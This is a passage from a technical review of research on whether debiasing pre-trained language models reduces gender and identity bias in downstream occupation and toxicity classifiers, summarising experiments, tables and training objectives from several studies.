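If bias transfers from the general model, β₁ should be positive and large. If the classifier learns its bias from the biographies, β₂ should dominate.

Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂ was 0.633. If "she" biographies make up ten percentage points more of one occupation than of another, for instance 25% rather than 15%, the log of the ratio is 0.0633 higher and the ratio itself is 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065). The paper calls this ten-point difference a 10% increase, but it means percentage points. β₁ was −0.018, so the largest reduction that debiasing achieved in the pronoun score, about 0.3, went with a ratio only 0.5% higher. The transfer hypothesis predicts the opposite sign.

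Upstream bias mattered more in the toxicity task than in the other task. A rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in the average negativity of RoBERTa's completions went with 3.7% more false positives, while a ten-point rise in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic went with 6.3% more. In the unmodified model, the coefficients for these two measures were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.65. Steed and colleagues conclude that the labelled data matter much more than upstream bias in both tasks, but for toxicity this conclusion depends on how much the toxic share varies between terms.

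The regression probably understates the role of upstream bias as well, because it uses the score from each template separately, and single templates are noisy. Averaged over templates, the pronoun score correlated at 0.43 with the gaps, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation, but single-template scores explained only 3%. When a regression combines a noisy measure with an exact one, such as the share of "she" biographies, it tends to attribute their shared effect to the exact one. The model effect also absorbs any change that shifts all occupations equally. This leaves only comparisons between occupations within each model, which can't show what debiasing a model would do, so the interventions are better evidence on that question.

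### Why balancing the labelled data didn't help

Equalising the share of "she" biographies didn't help, even though that share explains so much. The gaps stayed about the same however many biographies Steed and colleagues discarded, with a correlation of 0.94 between the original and fully balanced versions. The share is only a sign of something else in the data. Balancing changes how many nurses are women, but it doesn't change how biographies describe male and female nurses, and RoBERTa is good at picking up such differences.

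The toxicity result is more surprising, because deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term from the labelled data barely changed the pre-trained classifier's biases (their correlation with the original biases was 0.93). It classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Since the labelled data no longer contained the word, the association presumably came from pre-training. Without pre-training, the same deletion produced biases unrelated to the original ones (a correlation of 0.09), although that classifier was weak, which limits the comparison. A few mentions of identity terms in the labelled data were enough to bring the usual biases back.

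This is evidence *for* bias transfer. Pre-training can give a classifier a bias that its builder can't remove by deleting comments from the labelled data. Testing SentDebias on this task would have been useful, because fine-tuning can't restore an association with a word that the labelled data don't contain.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, had more success with balancing. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies, and measured how closely the gap between women and men in each profession followed the profession's share of women. Discarding biographies until each profession had as many women as men cut this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. The results may differ because these biographies still contained pronouns, which Steed and colleagues had removed. After balancing, "she" no longer helps to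 predict the profession, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it.

### Do other models behave the same way?

One small model and one debiasing method are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The method also had only a weak effect on the bias it was meant to reduce. A multiplier of 50 reverses the gender component and makes it 49 times as large, yet the pronoun scores afterwards still had a correlation of 0.87 with the original ones. The largest reduction, 0.3, means that the word "nurse" raised the probability of "she" relative to "he" by about a quarter less than before. A method that reduced bias further might have had a clearer effect on the classifier.

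In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, applying Context-debias, augmentation and extra dropout separately to each. All three methods reduced bias on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a third intrinsic test. After fine-tuning, bias was generally lower than in the original models for sentence similarity, but higher for occupation classification and natural language inference. In one version of BERT, Context-debias improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened the bias scores on all three downstream tasks.

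They compared 28 models, including the originals. Only two of the nine pairings of an intrinsic with an extrinsic score agreed to a statistically significant degree in how they ranked the models. When they measured intrinsic bias again after fine-tuning, only one pairing did. Cao and colleagues had found similarly weak agreement, but only among models that had not been debiased.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, used the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. Their tasks were biographies from 14 occupations and toxic comments about women or men. Besides gaps in error rates, they measured how much the classifier's output changed, on average, when they swapped the gendered words in a text. They also tried swapping gendered words and names in the labelled data. These are their results for BERT, where 0 is ideal:

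| BERT Large | True positive gap, biographies | False positive gap, comments | Effect of a swap, biographies | Effect of a swap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Augmentation in pre-training | 0.132 | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.115 |
| SentDebias | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Original, swapped labelled data | 0.122 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
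| Augmentation, swapped labelled data | 0.116 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The gaps varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs, so any effect of the three debiasing methods was too small to detect. This result covers only gender, but it is better evidence on toxicity than Steed and colleagues provide, because the methods were real attempts at debiasing and the classifiers worked.

SentDebias made the classifier's output much less sensitive to swaps of gendered words. Tokpo and colleagues applied it to the vector for the whole text, so it removes much of the difference between a text with "he" and the same text with "she" just before the classifier decides. It can't do much about other differences between women's and men's biographies, which still affect the true positive gap. SentDebias would therefore be of some help to a site that wants to treat comments the same whether they say "she" or "he",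 but it might not help a job applicant whose biography mentions a women's college.

Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed and colleagues for combining SentDebias with pronoun scores. They argue that because SentDebias edits a model's vectors after the model has computed them, the test measures the edited pronouns instead of the association with the job. When they reversed the test, predicting stereotyped words from gendered ones, SentDebias still had the lowest bias, so the objection makes little difference in practice.

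The closest replication is *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), from the bank Wells Fargo. It repeated the tests of noise, no pre-training and altered labelled data with BERT. The classifiers' gaps again stayed much the same when the general model was changed, and balancing the biographies again failed. But the study didn't apply any debiasing method to the general model, so despite its title, it doesn't show whether a good one would work. It also repeats the reversed false positive formula.

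They also add a way of changing the labelled data that did work. They found the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to "he" or "she" and deleted them from the biographies. In the pre-trained model, this reduced the gap for every occupation. They got similar results when they instead scored each word by its position along a gender direction in word2vec, which is how Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured gender. The average score of a biography's words identified the person's gender with 96% accuracy, so a builder could look for gender clues in labelled data that don't record anyone's gender.

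In occupation classification, the teams agree that debiasing the general model doesn't reliably narrow the gap between women and men. Webster and colleagues had found the same with augmentation and dropout. The teams also agree that the labelled data have a large influence, but disagree about which changes to the data help. Removing gendered words worked for Baksi and colleagues but helped only slightly in Tokpo and colleagues' tests, where BERT's true positive gap fell from 0.135 to 0.125.

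### Fine-tuning may overwrite the change

One explanation is that debiasing works at first, but fine-tuning undoes it. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) raises this possibility and calls it catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when trained on something new.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki checked whether fine-tuning undoes debiasing by saving their models every 500 training steps. Bias increased during fine-tuning on all three tasks, and the debiased models' advantage gradually shrank. The shrinking advantage is better evidence that debiasing was undone than the increase alone, because some bias normally appears as any classifier progresses from random guesses to learning the task, and it appeared in the original models too.

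They also noticed that debiasing held up best on sentence similarity, which has only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 biographies and 393,000 inference examples. A shorter training run leaves less time to overwrite the debiasing. But the similarity data also had the mildest imbalance between masculine and feminine words, and the inference data had the strongest. The three tasks rank in the same order by size and by imbalance, so either could be the reason.

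If overwriting is the problem, intrinsic scores should predict behaviour better when nobody changes the weights. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, 2024) found correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic gender bias of at most 0.25 after fine-tuning, and of 0.29 to 0.44 with prompting. The correlation was higher with prompting for all nine pairs of tests. But the study covered only eight models, all with fewer than 260 million weights, and with so few models a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

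Fine-tuning doesn't overwrite every association a model learned in pre-training. RoBERTa's association between "gay" and toxicity survived when the labelled comments never mentioned the word. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which studies image models, also finds that biases from pre-training can persist when the data for the new task don't contain them. Liu and colleagues found that BiasUnlearn's weight changes also worked on chat versions of the models, and they argue from this that pre-training embeds biases too deeply for ordinary fine-tuning to change. But their result may not apply to classifiers, because training a model to chat doesn't reward it for guessing occupations from a skewed set of biographies. These findings are compatible if fine-tuning mainly changes the associations that help the model predict the labels and leaves the rest alone.

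### The labelled data may teach the same stereotypes

A classifier can also become biased even if fine-tuning doesn't undo the earlier debiasing. Suppose a developer permanently removed all gender stereotypes from a general model. If fine-tuning then rewarded it for recognising surgeons in biographies that mostly describe men, it could learn a new preference for men from those examples. RoBERTa without pre-training became biased in this way. It had no earlier bias to restore, but it still developed nearly the same gaps. For occupations, the best-supported explanation is that classifiers learn bias from the fine-tuning data.

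Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki distinguish two ways a model can learn a stereotype from labelled data. The text itself may express one, as in "All Muslims are terrorists". Or the text may be harmless but the label biased, as when an annotator marks "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking". The second seems more important for classifiers. Fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict correct labels, not hidden words, so a hateful sentence correctly labelled as toxic needn't teach the classifier the stereotype it expresses. It could still teach the classifier that comments mentioning Muslims tend to be toxic.

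If the labelled data mask the benefit of a debiased model, repairing the data should reveal it. Tokpo and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. With BERT, augmentation in pre-training made almost no difference to the false positive gap on ordinary comments, but lowered it from 0.065 to 0.038 when the labelled comments had swapped copies. With ALBERT, the same change raised the gap slightly, from 0.029 to 0.038. Given the variation between runs, neither result is conclusive. In their slides, Steed and colleagues recommend working on both pre-training and fine-tuning, and above all choosing better data for both.

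### The debiasing may have been superficial

A third possibility is that debiasing did not remove the bias from the general model. Tokpo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BERT's vectors to distinguish words that are masculine by definition from feminine ones, then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It assigned 78% of them to the expected gender in the original model and 76% after SentDebias, while random guessing would match about half. SentDebias made this classifier much less confident, but a toxicity or occupation classifier can learn to amplify a weak signal. Gonen and Goldberg had found much the same with static vectors.

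Debiasing a classifier through its labelled data can be superficial too. Balancing the biographies had lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but when Orgad and colleagues froze RoBERTa and retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced data, it rose back to 0.70. Most of the improvement had been in that one layer, and the vectors underneath still contained the information a new layer needed to reproduce the bias. Anyone who reuses such a model for another task, assuming it is fair, could therefore end up with a biased classifier.

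But removing gender information more thoroughly doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier. Context-debias hid gender most effectively in BERT, reducing the share of stereotyped words assigned to the expected gender from 78% to 62%, but the true positive gap for biographies didn't improve. Orgad and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from their biographies, which made gender much harder to read from RoBERTa's vectors than balancing did, but the correlation between the gap and the share of women only fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Superficial debiasing may be one reason that transfer fails, but fixing it wouldn't be enough if the model can relearn the bias from the labelled data.

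### A more hopeful result in larger models

All these experiments used small models, mostly from 2018 to 2020. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested three newer generative models, Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". Like BiasUnlearn, their method lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the other one and limits changes to unrelated predictions. To avoid overshooting, it adds a penalty for any remaining difference:

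L_gap = mean of (p_stereotyped − p_anti-stereotyped)²

In Llama, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06. Without the penalty, Gemma went from strongly preferring the stereotyped answer to always preferring the opposite.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk from personal data written out as text, including the person's sex. Debiasing improved fairness in 23 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness. Many of the improvements were small. Llama's equalised odds gap fell from 0.300 to 0.280 on the income data, with no loss of accuracy, and from 0.275 to 0.265 on the employment data. The credit dataset is small and gave erratic results. There, the gap fell from 0.214 to 0.109 for Phi but rose from 0.130 to 0.240 for Llama.

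This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier work. Arzaghi and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so training had less opportunity to overwrite the debiasing. ADELE had also kept more of its advantage when its weights stayed frozen. In Arzaghi and colleagues' study, the debiasing also matched the task unusually closely, since both concerned money and stated the person's sex outright. A biography or an online comment contains many subtler clues. Jin and colleagues had already reported some successful transfer in 2020, though the conditions matter there too.

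Arzaghi and colleagues combined debiasing with adding a copy of each person's record, with the sex reversed, to the labelled data. In one set of tests, they froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its vectors to predict employment. They then measured the gap between how often the classifier predicted that women had a job and how often it predicted that men did. For Llama, the gap was 0.084 originally, 0.071 with debiasing alone, 0.080 with the copies alone, and 0.014 with both. Gemma and Phi followed the same pattern, ending at 0.014 and 0.016. The combination hardly helped on the income data, where Llama's gap fell only from 0.302 to 0.288.

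## When does a reduction in bias survive further training?

Most of the failures so far came from debiasing a general model before it had learned any task. Jin and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa on a task such as hate speech detection while discouraging reliance on identity terms, then used the result as the starting point for another classifier. The second classifier was usually less biased than one built directly on RoBERTa, although the improvement was much clearer on artificial sentences than on real posts.

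### Debiasing one classifier to build another

The procedure, called upstream bias mitigation, has two stages. In the first, the researchers fine-tune RoBERTa on a labelled dataset with an extra objective that reduces bias. They then keep the encoder but replace the classification layer with a new one that has random weights. In the second stage, they fine-tune the encoder and the new layer on other labelled examples without trying to reduce bias. Whoever builds the second classifier needs no list of identity terms and no data about users.

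They studied three kinds of bias, with two datasets for each:

- False alarms caused by identity terms, in posts from Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and from Stormfront (a white supremacist forum).
- False alarms on harmless messages in African American English, in two collections of tweets.
- Gender stereotypes, in the BiasBios biographies and in a coreference dataset called OntoNotes.

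Each experiment has two baselines. One is a classifier fine-tuned directly from RoBERTa. The other goes through both stages without any mitigation, because training on an extra dataset can change a classifier's bias by itself.

### Two training objectives

The first objective, explanation regularisation, comes from Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They had found that a fine-tuned BERT classified a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech, and blamed its over-sensitivity to words like "black". Deleting such words from all the text prevents this mistake, but the classifier then misses hate speech that depends on them. Kennedy and colleagues kept the words and penalised their influence:

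L = L_task + α × sum over identity terms w in the text of φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the change in the hate score when the program hides w. If "I am a Muslim" scores 2.0 and hiding the last word lowers the score to 0.5, then φ is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. With α = 0.03, the value Jin and colleagues used for hate speech, the sentence adds 0.0675 to the loss. The classifier can avoid this penalty by basing its score on the rest of the sentence.

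Kennedy and colleagues calculated φ by averaging over many alternative wordings of the nearby text. This isolates the effect of the word itself, so the classifier can still react to an identity term combined with an insult. They tested on news sentences that contain identity terms and are almost all harmless. A BERT classifier trained on Gab posts classified 77.8% of them correctly without the penalty and 90.1% with a strong one, while its F1 score on Gab posts fell from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the identity terms instead gave 89.8% on the news sentences, but F1 fell to 63.4. Jin and colleagues used a simpler φ without the averaging.

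The second objective, adversarial debiasing, trains two networks against each other. An adversary tries to predict the group from the encoder's vectors, for example whether a tweet is in African American English. The encoder tries to do its own task well and to make the adversary fail:

min over encoder and classifier, max over adversary, of (L_task − L_adversary)

L_adversary is the adversary's prediction error. The adversary increases the whole expression by reducing this error, and the encoder decreases the expression by increasing the error. Jin and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign, which would reward the adversary for failing and contradicts their description. Unlike INLP, this method changes the encoder's weights.

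Adversarial debiasing needs a group label for every training text, whereas explanation regularisation needs only a list of words. The two methods also suit different biases. Jin and colleagues found that explanation regularisation was ineffective for gender bias and that adversarial debiasing produced useless classifiers when applied to identity terms.

### Two halves of the same dataset

The easiest test is to split one dataset in half, debias the model on the first half and fine-tune it normally on the second. These are the results for Gab:

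| Training | F1 | False positive difference, Gab posts | False positive difference, templates | Accuracy, news sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only | 37.9 | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| First half, then second | 42.4 | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| First half with mitigation, then second | 43.8 | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |
| Second half only, with mitigation | 38.1 | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |

The template test has 77,000 artificial sentences covering 25 identity terms, and its score is Dixon and colleagues' false positive equality difference. All the news sentences count as harmless, so an accuracy of 81.4% means the classifier wrongly flagged 18.6% of them.

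Upstream mitigation more than halved the difference on the templates. About a third of that improvement came from the extra training data, since ordinary transfer had already lowered the difference from 21.5 to 17.7. Mitigation in the final task worked even better.

On real Gab posts, however, the difference hardly fell, from 35.6 to 34.3, which is within the variation between runs. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less reliable because it uses far fewer examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same measure dropped to 18.7 when they applied mitigation in the final task. More likely, fine-tuning on Gab posts made the classifier rely on identity terms again, more so for Gab posts than for other kinds of text. If so, a site that filters comments like those in its classifier's training data would gain much less than the template score suggests.

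The other datasets gave mixed results. For biographies, the average gap in true positive rate between women and men was 13.8 points with direct fine-tuning, 12.6 after ordinary transfer, 12.0 after upstream mitigation and 9.6 with mitigation in the final task. Upstream mitigation helped a little on this task, where generic debiasing had mostly failed, but most of the gain came from ordinary transfer. Upstream mitigation didn't help at all on one of the tweet collections, where the classifier correctly passed 73.6% of harmless tweets in African American English after direct fine-tuning and at most 71.1% after upstream mitigation.

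### New datasets and new tasks

A developer who releases a debiased encoder can't know which dataset its users will train on, so transfer to different data is a more realistic test.

| First dataset → second | Measure | Direct | Ordinary transfer | Upstream mitigation | Mitigation in final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → Gab | Template difference | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront → Gab | News accuracy | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
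| Gab → Stormfront | Template difference | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Gab → Stormfront | News accuracy | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Tweets → other tweets | Accuracy, harmless tweets in African American English | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Biographies → coreference | F1 gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | |

Compared with direct fine-tuning, upstream mitigation reduced bias in the first three pairings without making the classifiers noticeably less accurate. The results are less impressive when compared with ordinary transfer. From Stormfront to Gab, most of the fall in the template score came from the additional hate speech data, and the rest (from 14.0 to 12.2) is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The clearest gains from the mitigation itself are the four-point rise in news accuracy from Gab to Stormfront and the two-point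 rise for tweets. In the tweet experiment, upstream mitigation also worked better than mitigation in the final task, which made the results slightly worse.

Moving a model from biographies to coreference increased bias. The mitigation offset part of the increase, but starting from plain RoBERTa would have resulted in less bias. Predicting a person's job and identifying whom a pronoun refers to are different tasks, although both involve the same gender stereotype.

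Jin and colleagues also tried a much cruder edit to the general model, setting the vectors of the identity terms to zero before fine-tuning. On Gab this reduced the template score from 20.0 to 12.0, about as much as upstream mitigation did, so an edit made before task training can survive it. But F1 dropped from 49.6 to 43.8. When they did the same with words typical of African American English, accuracy on harmless tweets in that dialect fell from 78.8% to 62.4%.

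### Why some of the reduction lasts

Jin and colleagues looked for the reason in how φ, the influence of an identity term, changes as the weights change. In one small training step of size η, the change is approximately

Δφ ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇L_new

where ∇φ records how sensitive φ is to each weight and ∇L_new is the direction in which the new task pushes the weights. If ∇φ is small, φ will barely change, whatever the new task is. They found that upstream mitigation had reduced both φ and the size of ∇φ, and that both stayed small throughout the second round of training.

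There is also a reason to expect the new task to pull the model less towards identity terms. At the end of the first stage, the hate speech labels and the penalty pull the model equally hard in opposite directions. If both pulls are strong, the labels will draw the model back towards identity terms once the penalty is removed. If both are weak, the model has found a way to classify hate speech without relying on those terms. Jin and colleagues suggest that the transfer succeeds in the second case, but they didn't test this interpretation by, for example, predicting which transfers would fail.

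Generic debiasing methods such as SentDebias weaken associations between groups and other words, but they don't teach the model another way to do the classifier's task. When fine-tuning begins, identity terms may be the easiest clues available. Upstream mitigation teaches the model some better clues, such as insults and dehumanising language, and fine-tuning on a second hate speech dataset reinforces them. These results are therefore compatible with the failures that Steed and colleagues reported. They also weaken the case for a single repair that helps everyone, because upstream mitigation requires the developer to choose a task and find labelled data for it.

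### Several biases in one encoder

Debiasing an encoder on several tasks at once is one way to serve more users. Jin and colleagues trained one encoder jointly on Gab posts and tweets, with a separate classification layer and mitigation objective for each. After fine-tuning on Stormfront, the encoder had a template score of 8.4, compared with 11.0 after joint training without mitigation. After fine-tuning on a different set of tweets, it correctly passed 81.4% of harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 81.0% without mitigation.

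The benefit of mitigation disappeared when Stormfront replaced Gab in the joint training. The template score on Gab was 12.3 with mitigation and 12.4 without. With adversarial debiasing for the tweets, the score was 21.3, slightly worse than with direct fine-tuning. Stormfront provides only about 8,000 training sentences, a third as many as Gab, but Jin and colleagues don't establish whether the smaller dataset was the cause.

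Adding biographies to Gab and the tweets made training unstable. One combination of objectives produced the lowest coreference gap in the study, 4.9, but in only one of six runs. The other five produced classifiers that barely worked. A second combination was more stable, but its gap of 8.7 was larger than the 8.0 from direct fine-tuning.

In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) avoid joint training by giving each bias its own adapter, which a builder can add to the model or leave out. They report that this prevents the forgetting that can occur when a model is debiased for several attributes. But the adapters are part of the training for a particular task, so the builder still has to do the debiasing.

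### Does it help to freeze the weights?

To keep fine-tuning from overwriting the debiasing, Jin and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the new classification layer. From Stormfront to Gab, this lowered the template score from 12.2 to 7.8, though F1 also fell from 49.9 to 45.4. In the other direction, the template score rose from 6.9 to 8.2, news accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, and F1 dropped by nine points. For tweets, accuracy on harmless messages in African American English fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute these failures to the frozen encoder limiting what the classifier can express, which makes it rely on simple but misleading clues.

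They also tried a softer version, which penalized the squared distance between the current weights and the debiased ones. It made little difference in the transfer from Gab to Stormfront and slightly increased bias in the other two.

Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, had more success with a selective penalty. They debiased BERT by counterfactual augmentation and checked which attention heads had become less biased. During fine-tuning they held only those heads near their debiased values:

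L = L_task + γ × sum over improved heads h of c_h ‖θ_h − θ_h,debiased‖²

θ_h stands for the weights of head h, and c_h is larger for heads that matter more to the task. On biographies, the bias score was 0.018 for ordinary BERT, 0.013 for debiased BERT and 0.003 with the penalty. Accuracy was 72.2%, 66.8% and 66.1%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from 150 rounds of augmentation, and with 25 rounds it was smaller, but so was the gain in fairness (a score of 0.011 and an accuracy of 69.7%).

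Debiasing may fade because of the labelled dataset's size or its imbalance, and the same study helps to separate the two. Kaneko and colleagues couldn't do so because their largest dataset was also their most skewed. Liu, Afshari and colleagues took samples of 100 to 10,000 examples from the same datasets, all without any words referring to women, and found that smaller samples left less bias, so size matters even when the imbalance stays the same. No fine-tuned version showed much less bias than the debiased model it started from. On StereoSet, debiased BERT scored 53.2 before fine-tuning and between 54.5 and 54.9 after fine-tuning on three tasks. But StereoSet measures intrinsic bias, so this lower limit may not apply to a classifier's errors.

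*PEFTDebias* first trains a small module, about 1% of BERT's size, on text with swapped identity terms while keeping BERT's weights fixed. It then freezes the module and fine-tunes BERT on the task. The study compared adapters and LoRA with prompt tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the input, and sparse fine-tuning, which changes a selected few of BERT's weights.

| Method | True positive gap, biographies | False positive difference, Gab posts | False positive difference, templates |
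|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| All weights debiased first | 12.9 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Adapter | 13.2 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 13.7 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 12.0 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Prompt tuning | 12.0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

All four modules reduced the difference on real Gab posts, but debiasing every weight and then fine-tuning did not. The Gab scores use a different scale from Jin and colleagues'. For biographies, only prompt tuning and sparse fine-tuning helped, by about one point. The study doesn't report variation between runs, so an improvement that small could be due to chance.

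In these tests, the researchers trained the module on text from the same dataset as the classifier. When they moved the modules to new datasets, bias was mostly the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The exception was prompt tuning on natural language inference, where the share of correct "neutral" answers rose from 2% to 21%. Lauscher and colleagues had reached 56% on a similar test with a separate task adapter. The adapter adds new weights for learning the task, which may be why they avoided the problems Jin and colleagues had with a frozen encoder.

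Freezing a debiased model's weights does not guarantee that the reduction in bias survives either. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) added task adapters to a BERT model already debiased for gender. The resulting vectors still contained a great deal of gender information, and in one of the two tasks they contained more than those of ordinary BERT. Training only a few weights can also reduce fairness itself. In *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (2024), which used models that had not been debiased, adapters and LoRA reduced fairness towards religious groups in hate speech detection by up to 4.9% compared with full fine-tuning. On another dataset, they sometimes improved fairness for gender or race. Results were also mixed in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing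 Pre-Trained Language Models*, where adapters were much less biased than full fine-tuning with BERT but slightly more biased with GPT-2.

### What debiased task data changes inside the model

Upstream mitigation can work only if the debiasing reaches the encoder, because the procedure discards the classification layer. Orgad and colleagues developed a way to check this. They train a small classifier to predict gender from the encoder's vectors and calculate how much its predictions would shorten a coded list of everyone's gender. A compression of 10 means the list needs about a tenth as many bits as it would without the vectors. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

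For biographies, RoBERTa's compression was 10.1 before fine-tuning and 4.1 afterwards, so ordinary fine-tuning hid much of the gender information. Deleting names and gendered words from the training biographies lowered the compression after fine-tuning to 1.7. Balancing the professions gave 3.6 when done by discarding biographies and 8.5 when done by duplicating them.

These compression values predicted how much bias came back when the researchers retrained only the last layer on the original data. The model with the lowest compression kept its modest improvement. Its correlation between the true positive gap and the share of women in each profession was 0.70 before retraining and 0.71 after, compared with 0.78 for a model that had never been debiased. The model trained on duplicated biographies went from 0.73 to 0.81, slightly worse than the model that had never been debiased. Balancing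 the data by discarding biographies can reduce bias through the last layer alone, since the correlation was only 0.15 when Orgad and colleagues trained just that layer on the balanced data and left RoBERTa unmodified.

In coreference resolution, debiasing changed more than the model's last layer. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts and removing names reduced the F1 gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 to 2.4. After the last layer was retrained on the original data, the gap was 2.9, compared with 6.1 for a model without debiasing, so about three quarters of the improvement survived.

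Retraining one layer on the same task is a weaker test than Jin and colleagues' second stage, which changes the whole encoder. But the retraining result shows that you can't tell from a debiased classifier's scores on its original task whether its encoder has changed. Compression is a better guide, explaining 82% of the variation in the coreference gap between models, compared with 25% for CEAT, the contextual version of WEAT. For occupation prediction, compression explained much less, though more after retraining than before.

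### Unlearning in larger models

Arzaghi and colleagues debiased Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 before the models learned any task, as the unsuccessful studies had done, and still found fairer decisions. They call their method fairness-aware concept unlearning. Its full objective combines the gap penalty with three other terms:

L = −λ₁ L_stereotyped + λ₂ L_anti-stereotyped + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_KL

The minus sign makes training *increase* the model's error in predicting the stereotyped answers, and L_KL limits changes to unrelated predictions. This stage updates all of the model's weights, which then stay fixed.

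The debiased models were tested on predicting income, employment and credit risk, using records of 48,842, 22,835 and 1,000 people respectively. When a simple linear classifier was trained on the frozen models' vectors, fairness improved in 24 of 27 comparisons, and all three exceptions were for Gemma on the small credit dataset. When the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, fairness improved in 23 of 27. On the two larger datasets, the equalised odds gap fell by an average of 0.014 with the frozen models and 0.024 with LoRA. Adapting the models to the task therefore did no harm, as long as the debiased weights stayed in place. Nobody has yet reported what happens to these models under full fine-tuning.

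Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the difference in probability between "women" and "men" in the general models' answers to financial questions, but the equalised odds gap after LoRA fell by only 4% to 11% on the two larger datasets. Most of the unfairness must have come from something else, and the records are an obvious candidate. In the employment data, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs.

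With LoRA, the equalised odds gap and the gap between women's and men's rates of positive predictions each narrowed in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset (p = 0.019 for each). The accuracy gap narrowed in seven of the nine, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.089), although one passage in the paper describes all three improvements as significant. The test also treats the nine combinations as independent, even though they share three models and three datasets.

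### The conditions for transfer

The best-supported condition is that the model is debiased on a task related to the downstream one. Upstream mitigation carried over from one hate speech dataset to another but not from biographies to coreference, and the modules in *PEFTDebias* mostly lost their advantage on new datasets. Arzaghi and colleagues did not use a related task in the first stage, but their debiasing questions and the later decisions both concerned money.

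Keeping the debiased weights fixed, or nearly fixed, seems to help preserve the reduction in bias when the model has new weights to train for the task. But freezing the whole encoder and training only a single new layer on top of it is risky.

The debiasing also has to cover the groups that the classifier will encounter. Jin and colleagues' template and news tests used the same 25 identity terms that they penalised, so the results don't show whether groups missing from the list benefit. Webster and colleagues found that most of the effect of swapping names was limited to the names on their list. Unlearning generalised somewhat better. Llama was trained on gendered nouns in financial questions, and its bias on CrowS-Pairs, which also uses names and pronouns, fell from 0.62 to 0.43. Phi's fell only from 0.63 to 0.60, and neither result covers groups other than women and men.

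Even under good conditions, a builder who can debias the final task should do so. From Stormfront to Gab, the template score (lower is better) was 12.2 with upstream mitigation alone, 4.2 with mitigation in the final task alone, and 3.4 with both. From Gab to Stormfront, adding upstream mitigation to mitigation in the final task slightly worsened the score, from 3.8 to 4.5. Some recent work concentrates on fine-tuning for this reason. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) argue that debiasing during pre-training is too costly for large models and that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias. Ordinary fine-tuning aims for a low average error. They instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which aims for a low error even on the least favourable mix of examples.

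## What has debiasing done for toxicity and hate speech detection?

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text that is about some groups or written by members of others. Developers have tried to fix this by changing the general-purpose model, the labelled comments, the training objective and how sites use the scores. Changing the labelled comments has worked best so far, although the most impressive result comes from a test that suited the winning method.

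### Skewed data and mistaken labels

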